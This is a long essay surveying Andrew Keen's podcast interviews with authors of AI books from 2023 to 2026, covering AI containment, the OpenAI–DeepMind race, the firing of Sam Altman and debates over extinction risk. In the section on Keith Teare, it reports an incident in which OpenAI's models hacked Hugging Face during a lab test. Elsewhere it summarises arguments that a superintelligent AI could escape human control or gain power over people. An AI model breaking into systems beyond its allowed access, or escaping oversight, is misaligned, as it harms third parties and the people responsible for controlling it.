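# Andrew Keen's Keen On interviews with authors of AI books, 2023 to 2026

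## Andrew Keen, his show and the first AI books of 2023

*Keen On America* is a daily interview podcast by Andrew Keen, a British-American writer who lives in San Francisco. Many of the guests are authors with a new book, and since 2023 a fair number of those books have been about artificial intelligence, including the companies that build it, its effects on work and politics, and the possibility that it will cause human extinction. The guests disagree about what the danger is, and some doubt there is much danger. Keen was already known as a critic of Silicon Valley when he took up the subject.

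That reputation goes back to *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), an attack on what people then called Web 2.0, the blogs, wikis and video sites whose users supply the content. Keen had tried out the argument in an essay for *The Weekly Standard* that likened Web 2.0 to Marxism. He thought free contributions from anybody would destroy the authority of experts and the work of professionals, and bury good material under so much bad that nobody could find it. His next book, *Digital Vertigo*, came out in 2012. *The Internet Is Not the Answer* followed in 2015 and *How to Fix the Future* in 2018, according to the dates in First Things' *What Has Big Tech Done?* The last of these compares the digital revolution with earlier upheavals, an approach that appealed to the historian who hosted New Books Network's *Andrew Keen, "How To Fix The Future"*.

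The show began in 2010 as a video series on the technology news site TechCrunch. In November 2014 Keen moved it to the media company Techonomy, where his first guest was the biographer Walter Isaacson (Techonomy, 2014). The first notable AI interview, with Mustafa Suleyman on August 29, 2023, was episode 1686. The show had reached episode 3028 by September 8, 2026 (Keen, 2026, *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?*) and episode 3090 two months later (Keen, 2026, *An AI Communion of Saints*). That is about 1,400 episodes in a little over three years, or more than one a day. Few of them concern AI books, so any account of the AI interviews is a selection from a small part of the show. In one week of September 2026, according to the feed at Moon FM's *Eight Profiles in Cowardice*, Keen's guests discussed Trump's collaborators, Frederick Douglass, small-business millionaires and the nature of evil.

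### Transcripts, show notes and takeaways

A few of the AI interviews have full transcripts. Most have only show notes, usually a short essay by Keen, a line or two quoted from the guest and often a list headed "Five Takeaways".

The takeaways include Keen's own opinions, so they are not safe to quote as the guest's words. In 2026 Keen interviewed Charles Steel, a London investor who had written a book about how Elon Musk thinks. Keen's first takeaway in *Keen On America* is that Musk is "the Anti-Dario", the opposite of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. That is Keen's own opinion. He had praised Amodei on the show the day before, and he writes that he loathes Musk and that Steel doesn't. Another list, from an interview with a memory champion, includes the sentence "I pushed back on the book's premise", where "I" is Keen. The takeaways are good evidence of what a conversation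 covered and what Keen made of it, but the guest's book is usually a better source for what the guest thinks.

Recordings can also mislead. In *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen told listeners in 2026 that he had been in Europe the week before and that a bot imitating him had taken his place on the show. He also discloses in the notes of Keen On America that his wife, Cassandra Knight, is Google's vice president of litigation and discovery. Her job is relevant to any interview about DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

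Some terms come up often in these conversations. A large language model is an AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can, though guests define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Race dynamics are the pressure on companies or countries to move faster and take less care than they would without rivals.

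### Keith Teare, the regular optimist

The optimistic side of the argument comes mostly from Keith Teare, a British-born entrepreneur whom Keen, in *Keen On America*, describes as a co-founder of TechCrunch and a "long-time interlocutor". Teare publishes a newsletter, *That Was the Week*, and he and Keen regularly discuss the week's technology news. According to *Keen On America*, one of these conversations was about Silicon Valley's growing optimism about "a tech rebirth around generative AI", meaning AI that produces content such as text and images. A 2026 episode is titled "Let's Just Say It Out Loud: AI Is Not Dangerous".

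As Keen reports it, Teare thinks that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spent more than a year raising false alarms about their own products because they wanted regulation that would keep competitors out. Teare also holds that regulators treat consumers as children and can't keep up with the technology anyway. His example, which Keen reports in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, is an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a lab test. Teare argues that OpenAI caught the intrusion, stopped it and reported it faster than any regulator could have. He may well be right about the speed, but an AI system that breaks into another company during a test is an odd example to use in arguing that AI is not dangerous. Teare has also spent many years founding and funding startups, so he has a stake in this debate, as do the executives whose motives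 he questions.

### Mustafa Suleyman and the containment problem

Keen interviewed Suleyman a week before *The Coming Wave* came out, a book Suleyman wrote with the technology journalist Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was by then running Inflection AI, a startup with a conversational assistant called Pi. He now runs Microsoft AI. The book's "wave" is a cluster of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things.

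The publisher's description of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* defines the containment problem as "the task of maintaining control over powerful technologies". Suleyman starts from history, where inventors rarely keep that control. In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman remarks that the physicists behind the atomic bomb had no more power to prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford had to prevent a car crash. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire onwards, and finds that they spread more or less everywhere. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force in Air University's *The Coming Wave*, picks out one of Suleyman's examples of failed containment, the Ottoman Empire's effort to keep out the printing press.

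In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that work at every level. He compares it to guardrails and reserves a sealed box for extreme cases such as an engineered pathogen. He then gives nine questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain. He asks whether it has one use or many, whether it is made of atoms or bits, how fast its price is falling, and whether safe alternatives exist, as they did for CFCs, the refrigerant gases that governments managed to ban. He also asks whether a small actor can use it to do outsized damage, whether it can operate without oversight, whether it brings a large strategic advantage, whether it favours attack over defence, and whether its production depends on anything scarce.

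AI does badly on nearly all of these questions. It is general-purpose software that gets cheaper, acts with increasing autonomy and offers military and economic advantage to whoever is ahead. The exception is the last question, because advanced chips need rare materials, machines and skills. Suleyman says that this helps containment "in the near term", but he offers little other reassurance.

Keen's angle, according to the one-sentence summary at Keen On America, was "how to strengthen the nation-state in the coming wave of radical technological disruption". That question is central to the book's argument. Suleyman thinks that only states have the authority to contain AI, and that AI weakens states by giving small groups a capacity for disruption that once took an army or an industrial base. A government that responds by watching everybody may keep order, but it stops being the kind of state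 he wants to save. The publisher describes the dilemma as one between unprecedented harms and overbearing surveillance.

States are also torn between controlling the technology and being first with it. As Suleyman puts it, "Advantage and control point in opposing directions." His clearest example is China, which has strict rules for civilian AI but, according to Western defence officials he has talked to, no meaningful limits on military AI. He thinks regulation is necessary but, because of this conflict, nowhere near enough. A law such as the European Union's AI Act, still a draft when he wrote, does nothing about a country's fear of falling behind.

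Keen's questions are harder to establish. Lit Hub's *Mustafa Suleyman on the Coming Wave of Technological Disruption* has the same one-sentence summary as the show's own notes, and neither includes a transcript, so it is unclear whether Keen asked Suleyman how he could sell AI for a living and also call for its containment.

Suleyman's other interviews from those weeks show where he stood on risk. Harris's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), a conversation with him released the day before Keen's, lists among its topics "superintelligence" as a distraction from more pressing problems. A week later, in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he said, "I don't think there's any real harm at this stage", and credited governments with moving unusually fast. In 2023 he mainly feared a catastrophe caused by the proliferation of powerful tools, and was less concerned about an AI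 taking control for itself. His priorities have since changed, at least as a builder. He says he is now working at Microsoft towards a "Humanist Superintelligence" that always serves people.

### Can anyone carry out the ten steps?

The last chapter of *The Coming Wave* has ten proposals. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, audits to check that safety measures work, and export controls to buy time. Critics should learn to build the technology, and companies should tie profit to a larger purpose. Governments should build AI themselves and set standards, then negotiate a treaty similar to those on nuclear weapons. Researchers would have to believe in these measures, and the public would have to form movements to support them. The tenth proposal is to make the other nine fit together.

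Publishers Weekly called *The Coming Wave* a "shrewd debut", but other reviewers balked at this chapter. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), found many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their best argument is against the Apollo comparison. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could agree on what counted as success. They think an international safety programme is more like reducing poverty, because the parties disagree about the goal as well as the means. They also doubt that any existing nation or international body could detect dangerous AI projects around the world and stop them. They wonder whether Suleyman's ten steps are a case of the "pessimism aversion" he warns against in the book, the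 habit of looking away from bad news.

Worley agrees that the steps are "largely unattainable", and blames bureaucracy and cost. But he disagrees with Mitcham and Fuchs about the danger, which he thinks Suleyman overstates. If Worley is right about the threat, an unworkable plan does little harm. Mitcham and Fuchs find the case that containment is impossible compelling, and on their reading the lack of a workable plan is the most alarming thing in the book. Suleyman partly concedes the point when he writes that containment looks impossible "on the face of it" but must be possible, which asserts that a solution is needed but doesn't provide one.

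Three years later, the objection holds up better against some of Suleyman's steps than others. In 2026, as Keen told his listeners, the US Commerce Department informed OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed government approval of who could buy their most advanced models, though the arrangement was nominally voluntary. This is close to what Suleyman asked for, and reviewers in 2024 had reason to think it far-fetched. But there is still no AI treaty comparable to the nuclear ones, and the strategic rivalry he described remains the main obstacle.

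Suleyman also wrote in September 2023 that AI looked set to reach "human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, and he was broadly right. By 2026, Teare reported on Keen's show that big technology companies had told even their engineers to stop coding and run AI instead.

### Naomi Baron on what people stop doing

In episode 1717, later the same year, Keen interviewed Naomi Baron, a professor emerita of linguistics at American University in Washington, about her book *Who Wrote This?: How AI and the Lure of Efficiency Threaten Human Writing* (2023). According to the notes of Keen On America, they discussed how the lure of efficiency keeps people from knowing who they really are. The idea is that people find out what they think partly by writing, so someone who hands the writing to AI also hands over some of the thinking.

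The harm Baron describes comes from people in a hurry using a tool that works well, rather than from terrorists or runaway systems. Suleyman's guardrails would not help here, because an AI that passed every safety audit would still write the essay. In 2007 Keen feared that amateurs would crowd out professional writers, and Baron fears that the amateurs will stop writing as well. Keen went further in the episode's title, *Why AI threatens not just writing, creativity and thinking, but also democracy*, but he doesn't explain in his notes how the harm to writing would threaten democracy.

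Later guests told Keen stories that fit Baron's view. According to Keen's notes, the memory champion Nelson Dellis, who teaches computer science, complained in 2026 that his students can't write an email without ChatGPT. His anecdote doesn't show whether the students have lost the skill or would rather not use it. Teare described the opposite experience the same year, after using AI to write a book, *Who Owns Intelligence*, in under a week. "It's a realization of my individual self, not an alienation of it", he told Keen. But Teare had already written newsletters for years, and Baron worries most about people who start out writing with AI.

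## 2024: the race between OpenAI and DeepMind, and books on politics and work

In his 2023 book, Suleyman looked to governments to contain AI. Years earlier, he and his DeepMind co-founders had tried to help contain it themselves by keeping their technology out of Google's control after Google bought the company, but they failed. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion in London, describes that attempt in *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World* (2024), a double biography of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

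Keen interviewed Olson for episode 2240 of Keen On America in November 2024, the week Donald Trump won his second presidential election. The episode has a full transcript, so readers can check Keen's questions. A month later, her book won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, as The Bookseller reported, and Keen interviewed her again.

Olson writes about who controls AI. She told Hendrix (2024, *The Race for AI Supremacy*) that she would have called her book *Governance* if anybody would buy one with that title. She was intrigued that both founders worried less about killer robots than about a single corporation owning the technology.

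### Two founders who needed money

Olson mostly accepts the founders' ideals as sincere. Hassabis was a chess champion at 13, and during a tournament he decided the players were wasting brainpower that could go into curing diseases. He came to see AI as the way to apply more intelligence to such problems. Altman promised "abundance", meaning AGI would make everybody richer. Olson finds the word vague, and told Hendrix that some of the talk inside these companies reminded her of religion. One former executive remembered DeepMind managers saying they didn't need to worry about raising money, because AGI would abolish the economy.

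Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg planned DeepMind in 2010 over lunches at Carluccio's, an Italian restaurant near University College London. Legg told Olson that they didn't feel able to discuss AGI on university premises, because a scientist who brought it up was liable to be laughed at. A university couldn't have paid for the computers they needed anyway, so they started a company. British investors showed little interest in such a strange idea. When deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI, began to work, Facebook, Google and Microsoft started offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times their salaries. Hassabis concluded that he would have to take money from a large technology company or sell to one.

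Facebook offered $800 million. The founders wanted an ethics board with some independent members, which would have legal control over AGI if DeepMind ever built it, and Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board, so the founders took the lower price. The board, Olson told Keen, "never actually happened". (She dated the sale to 2015 on the show. It was 2014, the year given in net.wars' *Supremacy* (2024), a review of her book.)

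The founders then spent years trying to separate DeepMind from Google. When Google reorganised itself as Alphabet, a holding company with several semi-independent businesses, its executives told them that DeepMind could become one of these. The founders hired lawyers and designed a new kind of organisation. Olson called it a "general interest corporation" on Keen's show and a "global interest corporation" when speaking to Hendrix, whom she told it would resemble a UN agency or a charity. The founders approached Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining its board, and some of the people they approached said yes, though Olson doesn't say which. They flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Google signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement, to fund the new body with $15 billion over ten years. But Google changed its mind during the pandemic, and in April of 2020 or 2021 (Olson wasn't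 sure which on air), Hassabis told a meeting of all the staff that the talks were over.

The term sheet shows that the plan was serious, but also that DeepMind's independence from Google would depend on $15 billion of Google's money. Google could have kept its influence without a board seat by withholding that money. Olson was the first journalist to report the attempt, while at The Wall Street Journal, and her account is based on original reporting. One reviewer, Price (2024), in *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*, saw no sign that she had asked Google for its side.

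### OpenAI and the technology Google didn't release

OpenAI, by contrast, started as a nonprofit. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had seen some of its work and once tried to buy the company with Tesla stock. After Google bought DeepMind, he founded OpenAI with Altman and others in late 2015 so that no single company would have AGI to itself. Musk left within a few years. Altman needed more money than donors would give, so he put a for-profit company with capped returns under the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Olson calls the structure "a byzantine mishmash of the non-profit and corporate worlds".

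The race proper began with the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google gave away when its researchers published it in 2017. OpenAI built on it while Google kept its own chatbots private. Olson says Google held back because a good chatbot might draw people away from its search engine, when advertising brought in about 80 percent of its revenue, and because a chatbot that said something toxic would embarrass the company. OpenAI's staff feared that Google would release the same thing at any moment. "We're playing with Google's toys", one of them told her. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to catch up.

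This is a good example of race dynamics, because Google's caution, whatever the motives for it, lasted only until a competitor took the risk. At a tense dinner in 2020, Hassabis had already accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supremacy* (2024). In July 2026, Musk told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

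Olson concludes that both labs became "de facto product arms" of the companies that funded them, though neither founder had bad intentions. She compares the large companies to a gravitational field. Some reviewers judged the men more harshly than she does. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Supremacy*, found "reckless greed and ambition" in the same story. But Olson's account is more worrying, because better founders might have avoided an outcome caused by greed, whereas she told Hendrix that in the world as it is, the outcome may have been inevitable.

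The argument fits DeepMind better than OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind and could say no to it. Microsoft was a partner without a board seat, and Price points out that the deal left OpenAI with the independence Altman wanted. OpenAI turned commercial under its own management and has since become a giant itself. Needing billions of dollars seems to have been enough to change it, even without an owner.

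### What Keen asked

Keen's best questions were the plain ones about what happened next. They drew out the whole story of the sale and the failed spin-out. When Olson said that Google had cancelled the spin-out, he asked who at Google had done so. She didn't know, but assumed it was Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. DeepMind removed Suleyman from management after an outside lawyer looked into allegations of bullying, and Keen pressed Olson on why Google would then make him a vice president. She called it "a moral failing of Google". Keen doesn't mention his wife's job at Google in the conversation, but his questions suggest that it didn't make him go easy on the company.

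Keen was less careful about the technology. He credited Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, with large language models, and placed the invention of the Transformer in Toronto; Olson corrected him both times. More importantly, he described AGI as "machines that will have a kind of consciousness". Olson replied that she didn't know whether DeepMind had intended that, only that it wanted powerful AI. Keen insisted, "Well, that AGI is, isn't it?" She said there were different definitions, but added that consciousness "had always been part of the definition", and went back to the spin-out, leaving his mistake only partly corrected. The usual definitions, including the ones Olson gave elsewhere in the same weeks, concern what a system can do. An AI could do everybody's job, or escape everybody's control, without feeling anything, so a listener who thought AGI meant a conscious machine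 would probably misunderstand where the danger lies.

Keen told Olson that the Los Angeles Times had faulted her for not addressing the ethics of AI and that The Wall Street Journal had agreed. She disagreed completely, saying that a whole section in the middle of her book is about ethics and that the last quarter is close to a polemic. She described how large technology companies fund academic AI researchers, who then measure success by capability instead of fairness or human well-being. She also described how Google fired researchers who had warned about bias in language models. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, had been a guest on Keen's show.

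It was a fair answer to the question, but neither reviewer had made quite that complaint. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, the Los Angeles Times columnist Hiltzik (2024) objected that Olson was too impressed by AI. He saw "no evidence" that the machines were intelligent in any reasonable sense and thought they might yet fizzle out, a doubt that looks weaker now than it did then. Price, whose review appears to be the Wall Street Journal one, objected that Olson said plenty about bias but dismissed the danger that AI systems might behave destructively, for example by taking over critical infrastructure. In his reading, she treats anyone who worries about this as a crank or as a cynic changing the subject. He thought nobody could dismiss the danger while no one really knew what was happening inside large language models, and he saw no reason why people couldn't worry about bias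 as well.

Only Price's objection would have led to a real argument about existential risk, but Keen turned it into a general complaint about ethics. Price had said that Olson would rather talk about bias, and she did so in her answer to Keen. In Olson's defense, Kirkus Reviews read her book differently from Price and listed dangers ranging from economic collapse to human annihilation.

Elsewhere Keen asked more about the founders than about the problems AI might cause. Near the start he mentioned in passing that some people think AI might turn humans into footnotes, then immediately asked whether Hassabis was as nice as he seemed. When Olson offered to say more about the founders' "efforts around governance", Keen next asked whether the two had much in common as men in a male business. He brought up Hassabis's working-class background, and asked where Hassabis lives, whether he enjoys his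 money, and who might run Google after Pichai. Olson had heard from former executives that Hassabis could get the job. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described him as the head of Google DeepMind.

Some of this was useful, since Olson's book is a biography and personality explains part of the story. Hassabis cared about science and prestige, so he pursued games and several routes to AGI. He told his engineers that success meant two or three Nobel Prizes in ten years. Altman wanted a product and bet on language models. But Keen and Olson never discussed what an ethics board would have done with AGI, or whether a board of retired politicians could have controlled it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, discussed the difficulties of safety teams with Olson in a later podcast, *From Research Labs to Product Companies*, though its chapter on regulators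 lasts only two minutes.

Existential risk came up properly only in the last few minutes, when Olson raised it. She said Musk "truly is worried about AI as an existential risk" and had ended his friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, over it. This is a more respectful account of Musk's fears than the one Price found in the book, where Musk "went down the rabbit hole of AI doom". Keen didn't ask Olson whether she thought Musk was right, though there may not have been time, as she had to leave. He remarked that Trump was more interested in crypto, and finished with a joke about sharing the prize money with Altman and Hassabis.

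### Olson's forecasts

Keen quoted an Axios article which said that Trump's victory gave AI a ticket to run wild, but Olson disagreed. She thought Trump didn't care much about AI, so Musk would set the policy. She expected Musk's fears to lead him to push for safety measures, since he could put ideology before his business interests. Trump might well scrap President Biden's executive order on AI, she said, but he would put "something very similar in its place" that still made companies check their models for safety. Companies would, though, be free to drop their filters on toxic content, and chatbots would "say a lot of wild things".

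Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The order he signed three days later aimed to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI and had no such requirement. Musk spent his time in government cutting staff and spending, and left at the end of May. If he pressed Trump on AI safety in those months, it had no visible effect on policy.

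Something closer to what Olson expected arrived in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). One of the six is Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. Olson's November 2024 forecast was therefore right that the Trump administration would end up pressing companies to test their models, but wrong about when and about Musk's role.

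Her prediction of wild things was more accurate. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler in public posts, and later that month Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

In episode 2281, in December 2024, Keen asked Olson what she would add to her book, which she had finished at the end of 2023, and what she expected of 2025. His notes include the questions but not her answers. Which of the two labs has led since then depends on the measure. Google DeepMind had a good case for leading on model quality by the spring of 2025, when The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front* described Gemini 2.5 as part of a complete comeback. Its case was stronger by December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Gemini 3.

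OpenAI stayed ahead in users. In October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week, and Google's Gemini app had 650 million a month. A monthly count includes people who open an app only occasionally, so the real gap was wider than the figures suggest. The gap hasn't closed since. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. A month later Alphabet said that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

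A story about two rivals also leaves out a third, Anthropic, which comes up in the first interview only as the maker of Claude. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. His was one of several departures that, according to Fortune, raised doubts about whether Google could stay at the front.

### Marcus, Domingos and Skidelsky

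Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, drew the political conclusion that Olson mostly leaves to the reader. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he argues that if the companies can't govern themselves, the public has to do it. Keen presented the book as a polemic against "AI barons" such as Altman, who are building a future that suits them. Marcus's main complaint, in a passage that Hendrix quotes in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), is that AI companies expect citizens to absorb the damage from misinformation, cybercrime and cloned voices "without them paying a nickel". In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 487*, he explained that one of his remedies is an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. He also talked there about a "gullibility gap", people's habit of overestimating what AI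 can do. That gap is a good deal narrower in 2026 than when he wrote, because the systems have improved so much. The improvement doesn't weaken his case for an agency, and if anything it makes one more necessary.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, would rather use AI to change the government than have the government restrain AI. He came on the show for episode 2172 to discuss *2040* (2024), his satirical novel in which an AI called PresiBot runs for president. Keen was surprised that a leading researcher had written fiction, and took the book as both a warning about the technology's limits and a sketch of how it could make American politics more democratic. Domingos told him that by 2040 we might have something close to "an agora in a Presibot", referring to the square where Athenian citizens met. A machine could take in the views of millions of voters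 at once, which no politician can. But somebody has to build the machine and decide how it weighs those views, and Olson's account of DeepMind makes it hard to be relaxed about who that would be. Domingos also worries about control, though not about a superintelligence seizing it, according to Eye on AI. London Futurists describe him as a critic of both AI hype and calls to constrain AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson enjoyed the novel's plot but not its politics. In *Book Review*, he complains that Domingos replaces Trump's Republican Party with an invented moderate one open-minded enough to nominate an AI. The complaint is fair, and it is more serious if the book is read as a proposal, because the existing parties would have to agree to it.

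Robert Skidelsky, the economic historian and biographer of John Maynard Keynes, was more interested in what machines do to the people who live with them. His book *Mindless* (2024) had come out in Britain a year earlier as *The Machine Age*. His summary of it, also called *The Machine Age* (Skidelsky, 2024), divides the subject into how machines affect the way we work, the way we live and our possible future. He and Keen discussed Keynes's mistaken vision of the future of work in episode 2229, released in October 2024. Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would work about fifteen hours a week. Machines did make rich countries several times richer, as he expected, but with four years to go most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice that. Higher productivity from AI won't turn into leisure by itself either, and Altman's promise of abundance doesn't cover who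 would get the free time. Keen reports that Skidelsky sees no existential threat "yet", but Skidelsky goes further in the book. The Spectator Australia's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023) quotes him as ruling out a superintelligence that could destroy us because "science tells us that we cannot create such a being". The reviewer questions whether science shows this, and it doesn't, so "yet" is the safer position.

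## 2025: two histories of OpenAI, and the dispute over extinction risk

Olson told OpenAI's story as half of a rivalry. In May 2025 two American reporters published books mainly about OpenAI. Keen interviewed Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal in episode 2487, around the end of March, before her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, was out. In mid-June he interviewed Karen Hao, who once covered technology for the same newspaper, about *Empire of AI* in an episode titled *The Empire Strikes Back*. The two largely agree about Altman but disagree about the danger of AI. Hagey writes about a group of people who feared a future AI and may have brought it closer, while Hao is more concerned with people the industry is already harming.

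### Keach Hagey and the firing of Sam Altman

Keen thought Hagey could have called her book *The Salesman*. In her account, Altman's great talent is persuasion, which he used to bring in investors and researchers and steer the company towards language models.

Hagey also points to the irony that OpenAI, founded to counter the risks of AI, started an arms race that it had warned against in its own 2018 charter. OpenAI worried there about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival.

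Hagey dates the race from the release of ChatGPT, but an email that came out in the court case between Musk and Altman suggests that the competitive thinking began earlier. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before the startup Stability did. One advantage, he wrote, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The software developer Simon Willison posted the passage in 2026. Hurrying to release a model before a rival does is already racing, even if the email can be read generously as a plan to keep the field small and the race slow.

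The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Hagey gives two reasons for the firing. One is a conflict between Altman's commercial aims and a safety-minded faction linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The other is that the board distrusted Altman, believing it had seen "a pattern of deliberate deception". For example, Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund while telling the public that he had no equity in OpenAI. Both can be true, since the fund invests in other companies, but a board could reasonably expect to be told that he owned it.

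The two reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and it relied on Altman for much of its information. Directors who couldn't trust what he told them were unable to do that job, whatever they thought of effective altruism. Hao's reporting supports their distrust. She told Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future* that Altman has "a loose relationship with the truth", and that various people around him slowly came to believe he was manipulating them.

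Keen reports no remedy from Hagey, who was writing a biography. If the board was too weak to restrain a company in a race, the obvious remedy would be a stronger board. OpenAI did the opposite, and most of the directors who had voted to fire Altman left. When Hagey talked to Keen, Altman was still struggling to turn OpenAI into a more ordinary business, and Keen called its structure "seemingly irresolvable". Altman more or less resolved it that October, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit still appoints the board but owns only about a quarter of the shares.

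### Karen Hao's empires

Hao conducted about 300 interviews for her book and spoke to 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees. Altman refused to be interviewed.

Hao means the word "empire" seriously. The British East India Company began as a trading business, gained economic and then political power in India, and ruled the country with the crown's backing until the state took over. Hao sees the AI companies on a similar path, with Washington behind them. She also thinks they justify themselves as the old empires did, each claiming to be the good one that must grow strong because the others are bad. In her account, OpenAI brought this attitude to AI. DeepMind had talked about AGI earlier, but hadn't treated it as a race or as something that needed enormous scale. OpenAI presented itself as the anti-Google and set out to stay ahead by building bigger.

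This is the best part of the analogy. In a passage of the book posted on the Whiting Foundation's website, Hao writes of the old empires, "In an arms race, all bets are off", and people who worry about extinction describe race dynamics in much the same way. The analogy is weaker on force, because the East India Company had an army, while OpenAI has contracts, which people can sometimes refuse.

Her evidence of harm starts with labour. Mophat Okinyi worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing firm that OpenAI hired when it began to turn its research models into products. His quota was 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month. Some of the text came from the internet, and some came from AI models that OpenAI had prompted to invent horrific scenarios. The workers sorted each piece by type, including whether it described abuse and whether the abuse involved children, so that OpenAI could build a filter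 to block such text. They earned about $2 an hour. Okinyi began to lose his sense of self, and his wife left him and took his stepdaughter with her.

The filter was a safety measure, though. When Hao first reported the story, OpenAI told her that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity, and she wondered whom the company counted as humanity. The case helps explain why talk of AI safety sounds hollow to some of the industry's critics, since OpenAI made its product safer for users by having other people read the worst material.

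The rest of her list is energy, water and data. According to Keen, she cites a McKinsey estimate that the world's power grids must add two to six times California's yearly consumption to support AI. In Chile she met activists who held up a Google data centre for five years. It would have drawn on a rare public water supply during a drought. (The book covers the whole industry, despite its subtitle.) Hao doesn't think any of this was necessary. Before OpenAI bet on scale, researchers were developing smaller models trained on carefully chosen data. Scaling has since made models more capable, so her case now depends more on whether that capability was worth the harm.

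Hao used to recommend federal regulation. By May 2025 she had given up on it, and told Hendrix that pressure would have to come from below. She proposes going through everything the companies need, such as data, labour, land and electricity, and looking for places where people can withhold it. Artists were already suing, or altering their pictures before posting them to spoil them for training, and Hollywood's writers had gone on strike. She admits she doesn't have a specific recommendation for every case.

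This kind of pressure has some effect. In November 2026 investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). It would do less about a danger inside a laboratory, because residents who can block a new building still can't find out what a company is training in its existing ones. But fewer data centres would probably slow progress towards superintelligence, so Hao's movement could also help people with quite different fears.

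### Becker, Bender and Hanna against superintelligence

Adam Becker thinks those other fears are science fiction. Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, discussed *More Everything Forever* in episode 2512, on April 24, 2025. He told Keen that people should worry about how companies use the AI systems they already have, and that technology billionaires should spend their money on urgent problems such as climate change.

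The argument Becker rejects is roughly that intelligence gave people power over other animals, and AI could gain the same power over people. It could become far more intelligent than they are, then use that intelligence to improve itself further. Becker objects that this treats intelligence as a single measurable thing. If it is a loose collection of abilities, "more intelligent than any human" may not describe anything definite, and a system that improves in one respect needn't improve in the others.

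He is probably right that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but the argument doesn't depend on it being one. An AI that was better than people at programming, persuasion, planning and scientific research would be a dangerous opponent even if it was hopeless at everything else. Becker also connects Silicon Valley's talk about intelligence and population with eugenics, and names Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen. That may be a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is possible.

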